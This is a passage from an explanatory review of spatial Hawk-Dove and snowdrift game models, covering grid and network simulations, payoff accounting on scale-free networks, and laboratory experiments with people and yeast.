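With the middle column of payoffs, each type does best among its own kind. In the mean-field equations, hawks take over if they start above 4/7 of the population, and doves take over if hawks start below that. Durrett and Levin found that the winner in the patch model also depended on the starting numbers. In the reaction-diffusion equation and on the grid, one type won whenever it started at a positive density. It established itself in some region, which then expanded at a steady speed until it covered the whole space.

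The winner is the type that advances where a region of hawks meets a region of doves. Durrett shows how to find the direction when a single quantity describes the population. To apply his method here, suppose that the total density is the same everywhere and only the share of hawks, x, varies. Let s be the position along a line that crosses the border. With suitable units of distance, x follows

∂x/∂t = ∂²x/∂s² + g(x),

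where g(x) = 0.7x(1 − x)(x − 4/7) is the right-hand side of the replicator equation for these payoffs. Now suppose that the border keeps its shape, w, and moves at speed c, with hawks on the left and doves on the right. Then

−c w′ = w″ + g(w).

Multiplying by w′ and integrating along the line removes the w″ term, because the border is flat at both ends. What remains is

c ∫(w′)² ds = ∫₀¹ g(x) dx = 0.7(1/12 − 4/42) ≈ −0.008.

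Since the integral on the left is positive, c must be negative, so the hawks retreat. More simply, the type that earns more in an equal mixture advances, and here a dove earns 0.6 and a hawk 0.55. Doves are also denser when alone, at 0.8/κ individuals per site compared with 0.7/κ for hawks, which should help them further. The method does not work when density also varies, because describing the population then takes two equations instead of one.

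Doves can win on a grid from a start at which the mean-field equations would eliminate them. This is possible because individuals interact locally, which allows borders to form between hawks and doves. Chance also matters, because a random start on the grid contains, somewhere, a group of doves large enough to expand. A reaction-diffusion equation that starts with exactly the same mix everywhere has no borders, so it behaves like the mean-field equations. For doves to win in that equation, the starting arrangement must already contain a region where they are common enough to spread.

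Evilsizor obtained a similar result for players who choose the best reply. If at least one strategy is selfish, the more selfish strategy takes over, whatever the starting proportions.

### When hawks cannot live without doves

With the right-hand payoffs, hawks earn more than doves in every mixture, but a population of hawks alone dies out. Before deaths from crowding, the growth rates in the mean-field equations are

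f_H = 0.9 − 1.5x

f_D = 0.7 − 1.6x.

When hawks are rare, both types increase, but hawks increase faster, so their share x rises. Doves start to decline when hawks exceed about 44 per cent of the population, even if there is plenty of room. The total population shrinks once hawks pass 52 per cent, and beyond 60 per cent the hawks decline too. Doves still decline faster, so x keeps rising towards 1 and the population cannot recover. Durrett proves that both types die out whenever the starting population includes hawks.

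Durrett and Levin report that the patch and grid models disagree with both kinds of differential equation in this case. Durrett's 1999 review describes what happens on the grid. At first hawks increase faster than doves, until there are too many hawks and both populations fall. When few individuals are left, some of the surviving doves have nobody near them. Each of these doves reproduces at a rate of 0.7 and starts a colony, which would fill the space if it did not eventually meet some of the few surviving hawks. The hawks then multiply by exploiting the doves, and the cycle starts again.

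Mean-field equations cannot represent isolated doves. If hawks are 95 per cent of the population, then in the equations, hawks make up 95 per cent of every dove's neighbours, however few individuals remain. In a model of separate individuals, a dove may have no neighbours at all. If individuals are scattered at random with an average of one per hundred sites, the 5 × 5 square around a dove contains an average of 0.25 others, and the chance that it contains none is e^(−0.25), or 78 per cent.

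Averaging over all possible surroundings gives the growth rates below. They leave out deaths from crowding, so κ must be small enough for a lone dove to replace itself.

| 95 per cent hawks, one individual per 100 sites | Mean-field equations | Separate individuals scattered at random |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of doves | −0.82 | 0.52 |
| Growth rate of hawks | −0.53 | −0.59 |

The calculation scatters hawks and doves independently, so this reversal doesn't require clustering. It requires only that individuals are discrete and interact over a limited area. It can also occur without geography, in a patch model. Some patches lose all their hawks by chance, and their doves multiply and send out migrants, while patches with only hawks become empty. Clustering can also help, because offspring that stay near a lone dove have only doves around them until a hawk arrives.

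The same calculation helps explain a warning in Durrett and Levin's paper. When individuals on a grid move very quickly, their densities follow a reaction-diffusion equation, but this equation can behave differently from the mean-field equations with diffusion added. Fast movement scatters individuals at random, but they are still whole individuals, so the correct equation must account for doves that are alone.

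The doves benefit because the 5 × 5 square includes an individual's own site. A lone hawk therefore counts as living entirely among hawks and has a payoff of −0.6. This resembles self-play in Nowak and May's game. If a lone hawk could take food unopposed, scattered hawks would do better, and the doves' recovery would depend more on how often their colonies went undiscovered.

Durrett plotted the numbers of hawks and doves on grids of 50 × 50 and 150 × 150 sites. The fluctuations were smaller on the larger grid. The larger grid contains nine areas the size of the smaller one, and these go through the cycle at different times, so their rises and falls partly cancel out. On a small grid, chance could also end the cycle. Doves fill the grid if the last hawk dies, and the hawks soon die out too if the last dove dies.

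Durrett conjectures that hawks and doves coexist in this case, at least when they move fast. His lecture notes, also called *Stochastic Spatial Models*, say simply that they coexist. The nearest proved result concerns an epidemic, in which infected people correspond to hawks, susceptible people to doves, and people removed by death or immunity to empty sites. Durrett and Neuhauser showed in 1991 that if an epidemic can last forever without any new susceptible people, then infected and susceptible people coexist when new susceptible people appear at any rate, however slow.

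The usual Hawk-Dove game can produce the same disagreement if the animals also die from other causes. With V = 4, C = 6 and a background death rate of 1 subtracted from every payoff, the stable mix is still two thirds hawks, but its average payoff falls from ⅔ to −⅓, so the mean-field population dies out. Doves alone would still grow at a rate of 1, while hawks alone would decline at a rate of 2. In general, the mixed population dies out but doves alone grow when the background death rate is between (1 − r)V/2 and V/2, where r = V/C. Durrett's three examples do not cover these payoffs, but isolated doves could restart the population in the same way.

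### When offspring are born next door

Brown and Hansell's model allows several individuals on a site. Köppl, Lanchier and Mercer's *Evolutionary games on the lattice* (2024) allows at most one, but lets sites stand empty. Each player dies at a rate of 1 and sends offspring to a random neighbouring site, where they survive only if the site is empty. The birth rate is

λ × e^(payoff),

where λ is the same for both types and the payoff is an average over all the neighbouring sites, with empty ones counting as zero. A lone player therefore reproduces at the rate λ.

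If payoffs had no effect, a mean-field population would survive whenever λ exceeded 1. Durrett's figures for this simpler model imply that on a flat grid with four neighbours, λ must exceed about 1.65 for the population to survive. The threshold is higher on the grid because offspring start next to their parents, so many of them land on occupied sites even when the population as a whole is sparse.

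Köppl, Lanchier and Mercer proved that when λ is above the limit for survival, a type that does not harm its own kind wins if the other type harms its own kind severely enough. Doves do not harm their own kind, since they benefit one another by V/2. Raising C with V fixed makes the payoff between two hawks as negative as needed, so hawks die out on this grid once C is large enough.

In a well-mixed population, hawks survive at every finite C, because a rare hawk meets almost only doves. On the grid, a hawk's offspring live next to it. If C is enormous, neither the parent nor its offspring can reproduce until the other dies. The survivor can then reproduce, but it may die before it does. A single hawk and its descendants therefore never number more than two at a time, and they eventually die out.

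The argument requires all three facts: local births make the parent and offspring neighbours, the smallest possible hawk population is one individual, and chance eventually kills the last hawk. The proof does not establish how large C must be, so it does not determine what happens at moderate costs.

A companion paper, *Survival and extinction for a contact process with a density-dependent birth rate* (2024), studies a population with only one type. In the mean-field equation, only λ determines whether a very sparse population recovers, because its members have almost no neighbours to affect their payoffs. On the grid, each birth creates a pair of neighbours, so at every λ the payoff between neighbours can determine whether the population survives.

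Köppl and colleagues also simulated milder conflict on a 300 × 300 grid. Players of each type reduced their own type's birth rate by the same amount and had no effect on the other type's, so each type again did better among players of the other. Both types were still present at time 1,000, about a thousand average lifetimes.

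## What changes when players move, mix strategies or have unequal numbers of neighbours?

In most of the models so far, players stay in one place, have about the same number of neighbours, and either always fight or always yield. Doves often do much better when researchers relax these restrictions, but clustering is not always the reason.

### Players with very many neighbours

In 2005, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco put the snowdrift game on scale-free networks, where most players have few neighbours and a few, called hubs, have very many. Researchers usually build such a network by adding one player at a time. Each newcomer links to, say, two existing players, and a player's chance of being chosen is proportional to the number of links it already has. In a network of 10,000 players built this way, half have only two neighbours and about 24 have 50 or more.

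In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci repeated the experiment with 10,000 players who had four neighbours on average. Like Santos and Pacheco, they used the replicator rule, updated all players at once and added up each player's payoffs. Cooperation was high at every value of r, whereas on a grid the same rule usually leaves fewer doves than random mixing would.

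The hubs explain the difference. In the snowdrift game with b = 5 and c = 4, where r is two thirds, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get nothing, and in a mixed pair the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 1. A hub with 25 cooperating and 25 defecting neighbours gets 125 if it defects and 100 if it cooperates. Most of its neighbours get far less, so they tend to copy it whether it cooperates or defects. If they copy a defecting hub, its payoff falls towards zero, and it can then switch to copying a moderately well-connected cooperator nearby. If they copy a cooperating hub, its payoff rises to 150. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, describe this as positive feedback for cooperators and negative feedback for defectors.

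Cooperators can benefit from unequal numbers of neighbours without forming compact clusters. *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) compared two scale-free networks with the same distribution of neighbour numbers. One had purely random links, and cooperators dominated throughout the snowdrift range even though the many shortcuts kept compact clusters from forming. The other network grew by adding newcomers, so its oldest players became hubs that were also linked to one another. Defectors disappeared completely from this network. The unequal numbers of neighbours therefore account for most of the gain, and a cluster of linked hubs adds to it.

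Many real networks combine hubs with a high proportion of shared neighbours. In simulations of such networks, *Metric clusters in evolutionary games on scale-free networks* (2018) found a second way for cooperators to survive. They formed groups of players who were close together in an underlying space, and these groups shielded them.

### Adding up payoffs or averaging them

The advantage of hubs depends on how a simulation counts payoffs. Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the snowdrift example gives the Hawk-Dove game with V = 4 and C = 6. This subtraction changes the outcome when players have unequal numbers of neighbours and each player's payoffs are summed over its neighbours. The table compares a dove with 50 hawk neighbours to one of those hawks, whose only other neighbour is also a hawk.

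| | Dove hub earns | Neighbouring hawk earns |
|---|---|---|
| Snowdrift payoffs, added | 50 | 5 |
| Hawk-Dove payoffs, added | 0 | 3 |
| Snowdrift payoffs, averaged | 1 | 2.5 |
| Hawk-Dove payoffs, averaged | 0 | 1.5 |

The hub earns more and attracts imitators only in the first row. It gains 1 from each of its 50 defecting neighbours, so it can do well with no cooperating neighbours.

Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, measured the effect of raising or lowering every payoff by the same amount on networks of 4,900 players. They began with payoffs of 1 when two doves met and 0 when two hawks met. When they lowered every payoff by 1, scale-free networks produced less cooperation than a grid. When they raised every payoff by 1, scale-free networks produced no more cooperation than random ones, and the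 results varied greatly from run to run.

They corrected for this by subtracting from each payoff the amount a player can guarantee itself by playing safe. In the Hawk-Dove game, that is what a dove earns against a hawk, which is already zero in the payoff table, so adding up the table's payoffs gives the corrected income. A dove hub then needs some dove neighbours before it can convert hawks. With V = 4 and C = 6, two dove neighbours are enough to put it ahead of the hawk in the table, by 4 to 3. With this correction, scale-free networks still supported more cooperation than the standard theory predicts over much of the range of payoffs, and the cooperators clustered around hubs.

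Averaging each player's income over its neighbours removes most of the gain in cooperation. When Tomassini and colleagues did this in the snowdrift game, cooperation fell to about the level found on grids and random networks. They note that averaging may be reasonable if people with many contacts have less time for each, or if contacts take resources to maintain. Maciejewski and colleagues object that averaging makes players in different positions play different games. Suppose a hub has 50 neighbours, one of which has no other links. A benefit from the hub counts in full for that neighbour, but the same benefit given back counts only a fiftieth as much for the hub.

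*Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) examined how cooperation spreads from a few initial cooperators. As the average number of neighbours rose, cooperation decreased when payoffs were added and increased when they were averaged, so the two methods gave more similar results on denser networks.

Reliance on hubs also makes cooperation fragile. Tomassini and colleagues let their populations settle, then made one to five cooperating hubs defect. With added payoffs and the replicator rule, about a third of the snowdrift populations never recovered. With averaged payoffs, the same change had no noticeable effect.

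### Links that players can drop

According to *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, by Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, cooperation can survive on uneven networks where players have many neighbours only if players can change their links.

*Mutual Trust and Cooperation in the Evolutionary Hawks-Doves Game* (Tomassini, Pestelacci and Luthi, 2009) applied this idea to hawks and doves. The model starts with a random network of 1,000 players, half of them doves, with an average of ten neighbours each. Every link has two values between 0 and 1, one for each player's trust in the other, and all start at 0.5. On its turn, a player tries, with probability q, to replace a link. Otherwise, it may copy a neighbour under a version of the replicator rule that uses the corrected payoffs.

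A player is more likely to try to cut a link if its average trust in its neighbours is low, and it tends to choose a neighbour it trusts little. The neighbour can refuse the cut. If the cut succeeds, the player usually links to a neighbour of a neighbour it trusts.

Trust changes according to the difference between what a player earned from a neighbour and what it would have earned if that neighbour had played the other strategy. In the rescaled payoffs, this difference is as follows.

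| Encounter | Difference | Change in trust with ten neighbours and r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dove meets dove | r | +0.033 |
| Dove meets hawk | −r | −0.033 |
| Hawk meets dove | 1 + r | +0.1 |
| Hawk meets hawk | −(1 + r) | −0.1 |

Two hawks therefore lose all trust in each other after five updates. Two doves trust each other fully after fifteen, and neither will then choose to cut the link. In a mixed pair, the dove wants to cut the link and the hawk wants to keep it. Once the dove's trust is 0 and the hawk's is 1, an attempt to cut the link succeeds about half the time, so the hawk can delay the separation but seldom prevent it.

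Doves took over the population across almost the whole range of payoffs, even when q was only 0.2. At r = ⅓, for example, random mixing would give two thirds doves, but here every player became a dove. Over most of the range, doves could win even if they started as only 1 per cent of the population.

Tomassini and colleagues then turned the 30 per cent best-connected doves into hawks. At r = 0.6, doves took over again in every run. At r = 0.9, half the runs with q = 0.2 ended with only hawks, but doves recovered at q = 0.5 and q = 0.8 even after falling below 10 per cent of the population.

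Doves gain here because they cluster. A typical cluster had a well-connected dove at its centre, and many of that dove's neighbours were also linked to one another. A dove at the edge of a cluster can replace its hawk neighbours in this model, whereas on a grid it must keep meeting them. Doves therefore avoid most of the exploitation that long borders with hawks cause under the replicator rule.

### Players who move

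Players can also escape a bad neighbourhood by moving. In *Dynamical patterns of coexisting strategies in a hybrid discrete-continuum spatial evolutionary game*, Burgess, Schofield and colleagues (2016) simulated individuals who wander at random over a grid and play only against others on the same site. In some simulations, every player also releases a chemical that spreads and decays, and players tend to move towards higher concentrations of it (chemotaxis). The model is a hybrid because it follows players as individuals but treats the chemical as a continuous density.

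Players play up to four rounds per time step and live for 100 steps. Each player has as many offspring as the whole-number part of its total payoff, and offspring start on their parent's site. The population can therefore grow or shrink, as in Durrett and Levin's model.

The main simulations set V = 0.04 and C = 0.03 and introduced one hawk into a population of 4,999 scattered doves. Since V exceeds C, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the doves would die out in a randomly mixing population of fixed size. A block of doves could not grow on a fixed eight-neighbour grid either, because growth there requires V/C to be below 5/6.

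When players could move and their numbers could change, hawks and doves coexisted. The hawks first spread in a nearly circular wave that destroyed most of the doves. Behind the wave, hawks had few doves to exploit and died out within a few generations, but small groups of both types survived. These grew into dense, winding bands of doves, followed by thinner bands of hawks.

Hawks fail without doves because they gain payoff slowly from each other. A player needs a total payoff of 1 to leave one offspring. A dove among doves reaches this in 50 rounds on average, and a hawk among doves in 25, but a hawk among hawks needs 200 of the 400 rounds possible in its lifetime. Hawks alone can therefore sustain themselves only where they are crowded enough to play often. The doves' recovery resembles the cycle Durrett described, in which surviving doves start colonies that hawks later discover.

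The chemical signal raised the share of doves, but hawks and doves also coexisted without it. Burgess and colleagues compared populations where everyone reproduces at the end of life with populations where players reproduce as soon as they have earned enough. In the second kind, V = 0.03 and C = 0.04, so random mixing would give 25 per cent doves.

| Reproduction and signal | Average number of doves | Average number of hawks | Share of doves |
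|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of life, no signal | 39,853 | 15,820 | 72% |
| At the end of life, with signal | 103,450 | 21,118 | 83% |
| As soon as possible, no signal | 195,590 | 7,039 | 97% |
| As soon as possible, with signal | 197,080 | 4,631 | 98% |

Burgess and colleagues suggest that the signal helps doves by bringing players of the same type together, so hawks waste more of their rounds on one another. However, when the amount of signal each player released started at zero and could evolve, it stayed low, and the numbers of hawks and doves were close to those without a signal.

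How clustering helps doves depends on when players reproduce. With reproduction at the end of life, doves survive in dense groups that regrow after hawks have passed. With immediate reproduction, doves spread almost evenly over the grid, and hawks form small, crowded islands that leave empty holes. In this second case, doves do well mainly because the hawks cluster. At these payoffs, hawks that play each other lose an average of 0.005 each per round, so a crowded island of hawks cannot support itself.

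Both types can die out even when players move. This happened with immediate reproduction, C = 0.03 and some intermediate values of V, and the signal widened this range of V.

### Players who sometimes fight and sometimes yield

On a grid, unlike in a well-mixed population, it can matter whether each player always plays hawk or always plays dove, or mixes the two. The online tutorial that accompanies Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 paper includes simulations in which each player has its own probability, p, of cooperating.

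As EvoLudo describes the model, a player's payoff is an average over many encounters with each neighbour. If payoffs came from single encounters, chance would destroy the spatial patterns and the result would match that of random mixing. Neighbours compete for a site much as in Hauert and Doebeli's main experiment, except that a lower earner occasionally takes it. Offspring inherit their parent's p with small mutations.

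Changing the timing of updates reversed the effect of space on cooperation. At a value of r where a well-mixed population would cooperate 30 per cent of the time, a grid with synchronous updating settled at about 10 per cent. With asynchronous updating and the same payoffs, cooperation rose above the well-mixed level. This is unexpected because researchers had generally thought that any added randomness, including random timing, favours defection.

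A calculation shows how cooperation could end up on either side of 30 per cent. Suppose that everyone has eight neighbours and cooperates with probability p, and that one mutant cooperates slightly more, with probability p + δ. In the rescaled payoffs, the mutant's average payoff changes by δ(1 − r − p). Each of its neighbours gains δ(1 + r − p)/8 from the mutant's extra cooperation. At r = 0.7, the mutant gains more than its neighbours only if

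0.3 − p > (1.7 − p)/8,

that is, if p is below 0.1. A lone mutant that cooperates more is therefore at a disadvantage against its neighbours well before cooperation reaches 30 per cent.

Now suppose that many such mutants fill one side of a straight border. A mutant at the border has five mutant neighbours, while the player opposite has three. The mutant earns more if

0.3 − p + (5/8)(1.7 − p) > (3/8)(1.7 − p),

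which holds when p is below 0.58. Groups of similar players can therefore push cooperation far above the level at which a lone mutant fails.

The final level depends on how often slightly more cooperative players form groups before their neighbours replace them. Asynchronous updating may make this easier, but the calculation compares payoffs at a single moment, so it does not show why. Any such groups would also look different from the clusters in earlier sections. EvoLudo reports that players' probabilities of cooperating varied much less in the Hawk-Dove game than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a grid of mixed strategies has no sharp division between hawks and doves.

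### When players have different payoffs

All these models give everyone the same payoff table. In *Evolutionary game selection creates cooperative environments*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2023) gave each player its own table, so that some played a snowdrift game and others a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a Harmony Game (where cooperating is always the best reply). Each pair played twice, once with each player's table. Players could copy a neighbour's table as well as its strategy, using the Fermi rule. All tables had the same total payoff, to avoid favouring games with larger payoffs.

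On a 50 × 50 grid where 20 per cent of players cooperated at the start, the snowdrift game always died out, and Stag Hunts became the most common game. Cooperation was higher when players with similar games started near one another than when the games were scattered at random.

The fixed total suggests why the snowdrift game loses. The table compares two games that the model allows.

| | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt |
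|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators earn | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Two defectors earn | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| A defector earns from a cooperator | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| A cooperator earns from a defector | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The Snowdrift (Hawk-Dove) payoff table gives higher payoffs than the Stag Hunt table only when two players behave differently. Copying makes neighbours behave alike, so players with the Stag Hunt table get higher payoffs and others adopt it. The grid therefore encourages cooperation in this model, but it does not help doves in the Hawk-Dove game, because players stop playing that game.

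Hubs also had a large influence here. Sadekar and colleagues placed three cooperators on the best-connected sites of a scale-free network of 2,500 players. When players had a one in ten chance of considering a new payoff table at each update, about 2,000 of them ended up cooperating.

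## Has the effect been seen in people, animals or microbes?

A full test of the spatial Hawk-Dove models would need players with Hawk-Dove payoffs, neighbours who stay the same long enough for clusters to form, and a record of how players change strategy. Each experiment with people or yeast covers only one or two of these.

### People who play everyone

The prediction for a well-mixed population holds up well in the laboratory. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested the game without spatial structure. They recruited 94 students for eight sessions and set V = 12 and C = 18, so V/C was two thirds, as in the example with V = 4 and C = 6. In each two-minute period, players could switch strategy as often as they liked, and each earned the average payoff against everyone else in the session. The computer chose the starting strategies at random, so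 about half the players began as hawks. Within a few seconds, the average share of hawks rose to about two thirds and stayed there.

At any moment, only about 60 per cent of players were using the strategy with the higher payoff. This fits the theory, since the two strategies have almost the same payoff at equilibrium. Players also tended to specialise in one strategy, which supports the usual assumption in grid models that each player is either a hawk or a dove.

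Fast feedback may have helped. Oprea and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Friedman, which had only 10 to 16 rounds of each game, the number of hawks was within two players of the prediction in almost seven eighths of cases, but within one player in less than a third.

In half of the periods, Oprea and colleagues divided the players into two equal groups, and each player met only members of the other group. The payoffs and the screen were the same, and nobody told the players which arrangement they were in. Since the best reply is the opposite of the opponent's strategy, theory predicts that one group will become all hawks and the other all doves.

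| | Everyone meets everyone: predicted | Observed | Two groups: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of hawks | 67% | about 67% | 50% | about 58% |
| Gap between the groups' shares of hawks | 21 points, by chance | 23 points | 100 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 56% | 55% | 100% | 77% |

The two groups amount to a simple network, so the experiment shows that changing who meets whom can lower the share of hawks even if the payoffs stay the same. But the doves did not gain by clustering, because they ended up mostly in one group and nearly all their opponents were hawks.

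Two experiments also tested the snowdrift game's payoffs without a grid. In *If cooperation is likely punish mildly* (2013), 320 students played in groups of five, and cooperation fell as r rose, as the theory predicts. In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas* (Kümmerli et al., 2007), people played repeatedly with r = 0.5, and cooperation was higher than in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Fixed networks and chosen partners

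Kovářík, Mengel and Romero came closer to the spatial models by giving people fixed neighbours in a game where the best reply is to act differently from the other player. In *(Anti-) Coordination in Networks* (2010), they said they knew of no earlier experiment with such a game on a network. They placed 224 students in networks of eight for 20 rounds. Some networks were rings, where everyone had two neighbours, and others gave a few players more neighbours than the rest.

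In the unequal networks, the best-connected player almost always got the outcome it preferred. Kovářík and colleagues explain that one neighbour's change of action hardly affects the average payoff of a player with many neighbours, so that player seldom switches, while a neighbour with few links adjusts quickly. These hubs were influential because others gave way to them, rather than copying them as in the scale-free simulations of the previous section. If people treat hubs in a Hawk-Dove game the same way, the best-connected players should tend to be hawks.

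The payoffs are not quite those of Hawk-Dove, though. The game had four actions. Of the two that lead to the highest joint earnings, the aggressive one earns 70 against the yielding one, which earns 40. Two players who both yield earn only 20 each. A yielding player therefore earns more against an aggressive opponent, whereas a dove in Hawk-Dove earns more against another dove. Since yielding players gain nothing by clustering in this game, the experiment tests how people respond to their neighbours but cannot test dove clusters.

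*Network Effects on Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang and Du, included a "shirking" game, in which an action becomes less attractive as more of a person's network neighbours take it. People with more neighbours made the socially beneficial choice less often. The game is similar to snowdrift, but the study did not test whether cooperators form clusters.

Other experiments used the Hawk-Dove game itself but let people choose their partners. In *Forward-looking behavior in Hawk–Dove games in endogenous networks* (2012), Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Ott let people change their links and their strategy at any time. Players considering a switch from hawk to dove seemed to anticipate how others would then change their links. They were less far-sighted when a quick profit was available. This partly supports the models in which players can drop hawks as partners, though those models assume that players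 copy others, while these players seemed to anticipate others' reactions.

In *Coordination on egalitarian networks from asymmetric relations*, Tsvetkova and Buskens (2013) also let players act differently towards each partner in the game of chicken, another name for Hawk-Dove. A player can then be a hawk to one partner and a dove to another, so the population has no clear clusters of either type.

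### How people change strategy

The effect of space on doves depends heavily on how players update their strategies. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, measured how people do this with 400 students in 25 groups of 16. Each group played 25 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma on a 4 × 4 grid with opposite edges joined. Each player had four neighbours and saw what those neighbours chose and earned after each round. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other 10 the computer reshuffled them every round.

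In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62 per cent of choices at the start were consistent with best-takes-over. Someone choosing between two strategies at random would match the rule half the time, so if random choice explains the 38 per cent of choices that broke the rule, about another 38 per cent matched it by luck. That leaves 24 per cent for real copying. The share that broke the rule shrank by about 4 per cent of its value each round, to about 15 per cent by round 25. By the same reasoning, about 30 per cent of choices were then random and 70 per cent were copying.

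Players also switched strategy when none of their neighbours was using the other one, which no standard copying rule allows. Cooperators whose four neighbours all cooperated defected in the next round 28 per cent of the time, although this figure is based on only 45 cases. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched 25 per cent of the time, based on 1,400 cases.

This much random choice would make some predictions about doves hard to test. If 30 per cent of choices are random, at least 15 per cent of all choices will be dove, even under a rule that would otherwise eliminate doves. At r = 0.8 on an eight-neighbour grid, the replicator rule leaves no doves and random mixing gives 20 per cent, but the two might look much the same in a laboratory.

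The students were also more likely to switch when a neighbour using the other strategy was further ahead in payoff. Traulsen and colleagues estimated that this response was strong enough that results for weak selection may not always apply to people. Defectors were more reluctant to switch than cooperators with the same difference in payoff, an asymmetry that the usual rules leave out.

It is uncertain whether any of this was copying, because in a Prisoner's Dilemma a player who copies the highest earner will usually defect, and so will one who ignores other people's earnings and works out the best reply. Kovářík, Mengel and Romero (2018), in *Learning in network games*, separated such explanations by recording which information people asked to see between rounds, since someone who never looks at a neighbour's payoff cannot be copying the neighbour who earned most. The study used the same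 four-action game on networks of eight.

Participants almost never imitated others. Most either chose the best reply to their neighbours' last actions or repeated actions that had earned them high payoffs before. People with one neighbour tended to use best replies, and people with several more often relied on their own past payoffs, which takes less information. Estimates based on choices alone included some rules that participants could not have been using, because they had not looked at the information those rules require.

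This casts some doubt on whether the copying models describe people well. If people also choose best replies in a Hawk-Dove game, placing them on a grid should hardly change the number of doves, as in the simulations of best-reply players. The evidence comes from a related game with more actions, so it makes this outcome plausible but doesn't establish it.

### Do cooperators form lasting clusters?

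In Traulsen and colleagues' experiment, keeping neighbours fixed rather than reshuffling them made no significant difference to cooperation. Cooperation started at about 70 per cent in both cases and then declined, and no stable clusters of cooperators appeared. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the same data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* and found that people updated their strategies in the same way under both arrangements.

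The payoffs make this a weak test of some models. Cooperating cost a player €0.10 per neighbour and gave each neighbour €0.30, so the cost was a third of the benefit. At this ratio, cooperators on a four-neighbour grid die out under the replicator rule, so that rule also predicts no lasting clusters. Under best-takes-over, cooperators should advance along a straight border, because a cooperator there earns €0.90 and the defector opposite earns €0.70. The absence of clusters therefore counts mainly against best-takes-over.

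A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had 169 people on a 13 × 13 grid play nearly the same game that Nowak and May had simulated, with a temptation to defect of 1.43. Clusters of cooperators keep growing at that value under Nowak and May's rule, but in the experiment cooperation fell to a low level.

Many of these players were what the researchers call moody conditional cooperators. Their willingness to cooperate depended on how many of their neighbours had cooperated in the last round and on whether they had cooperated themselves. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) simulated players with these habits on several networks. Cooperation was neither higher nor lower on these networks than in a well-mixed population.

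In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) let people move around a grid with empty sites. Clusters of cooperators formed but broke up within a few rounds, because the cooperators at the edges stopped tolerating defectors. Dove clusters might instead break up from the middle, since a dove gains most by switching to hawk when all its neighbours are doves.

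*Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation* describes experiments in which people arranged in a ring paid to benefit all their neighbours. A fixed network sustained cooperation when the payoffs and number of neighbours were suitable. The paper suggests that earlier experiments found no benefit because they had used unsuitable combinations of the two. All these studies test clustering in the Prisoner's Dilemma, not in the Hawk-Dove game.

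### Yeast that share sugar

Experiments with microbes don't depend on how people think, because a strain spreads by reproducing. Baker's yeast prefers simple sugars such as glucose. When only sucrose is available, a cell can make an enzyme, invertase, that splits the sucrose into simple sugars just outside the cell. Making the enzyme uses some of the cell's resources, but according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the producer captures only about 1 per cent of the resulting sugar. The rest drifts away, and any cell can use it.

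In 2009, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden grew invertase producers in well-mixed cultures with a strain they had altered to make none. According to *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities*, they also made the producers dependent on an outside supply of histidine, a nutrient, which let them adjust how well the producers grew. Over a wide range of conditions, each strain could invade the other when it was rare, and the two coexisted, which is the defining feature of a snowdrift game.

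Producers and non-producers stay in balance because producers keep a small share of the simple sugar they make. When producers are rare, this sugar is scarce and an extra 1 per cent is valuable. When they are common, there is plenty of sugar for everyone, so the extra amount adds little growth and non-producers benefit from avoiding the burden of production.

In the abstract of a talk, *Games microbes play*, Gore then reported that "spatial structure always aids the evolution of cooperation" in the yeast game, and he contrasted this with Hauert and Doebeli's 2004 result. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing whether space helps doves. However, the abstract does not give the size of the effect or describe how the cells were arranged, so the strength of the evidence is hard to judge.

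Even a large effect in yeast would not show that Hauert and Doebeli's simulations were wrong. Their simulated players replace neighbours who earn less, while yeast cells divide and spread into the space around them. Death-birth updating is closer to how yeast reproduce and favours doves when selection is weak, so this difference could explain the disagreement.

The yeast game also differs from Hawk-Dove. Gore points out that glucose suppresses invertase production, so the producing strain cooperates only when it competes with non-producers. Its cells are more like players who choose a best reply than like lifelong doves, so counting them does not show how many are cooperating.

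The other difference is in which mix is best for the group. In the rescaled Hawk-Dove game, a population with a share x of hawks has an average payoff of 1 − x², which is highest when there are no hawks. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, found that yeast can do better as a mixture than as producers alone. Hawk-Dove payoffs cannot produce this result, because a hawk and a dove together earn the same as two doves.

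A photograph in *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010) shows producers and non-producers competing on agar, a solid gel on which cells stay near their relatives. The producers' colonies are large and the non-producers' are small, as one would expect if producers in a colony benefit mostly one another. But the photograph does not show how the same strains would have fared in a mixed culture.

### What a test on animals would need

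Animal contests inspired the game, but animals are harder to manipulate than microbes. To test for dove clusters, a field study would have to record where individuals live and how readily each one fights, then check whether peaceful animals have peaceful neighbours more often than expected by chance. Doebeli and Hauert call this kind of pattern positive assortment and consider it essential to any mechanism that promotes cooperation.

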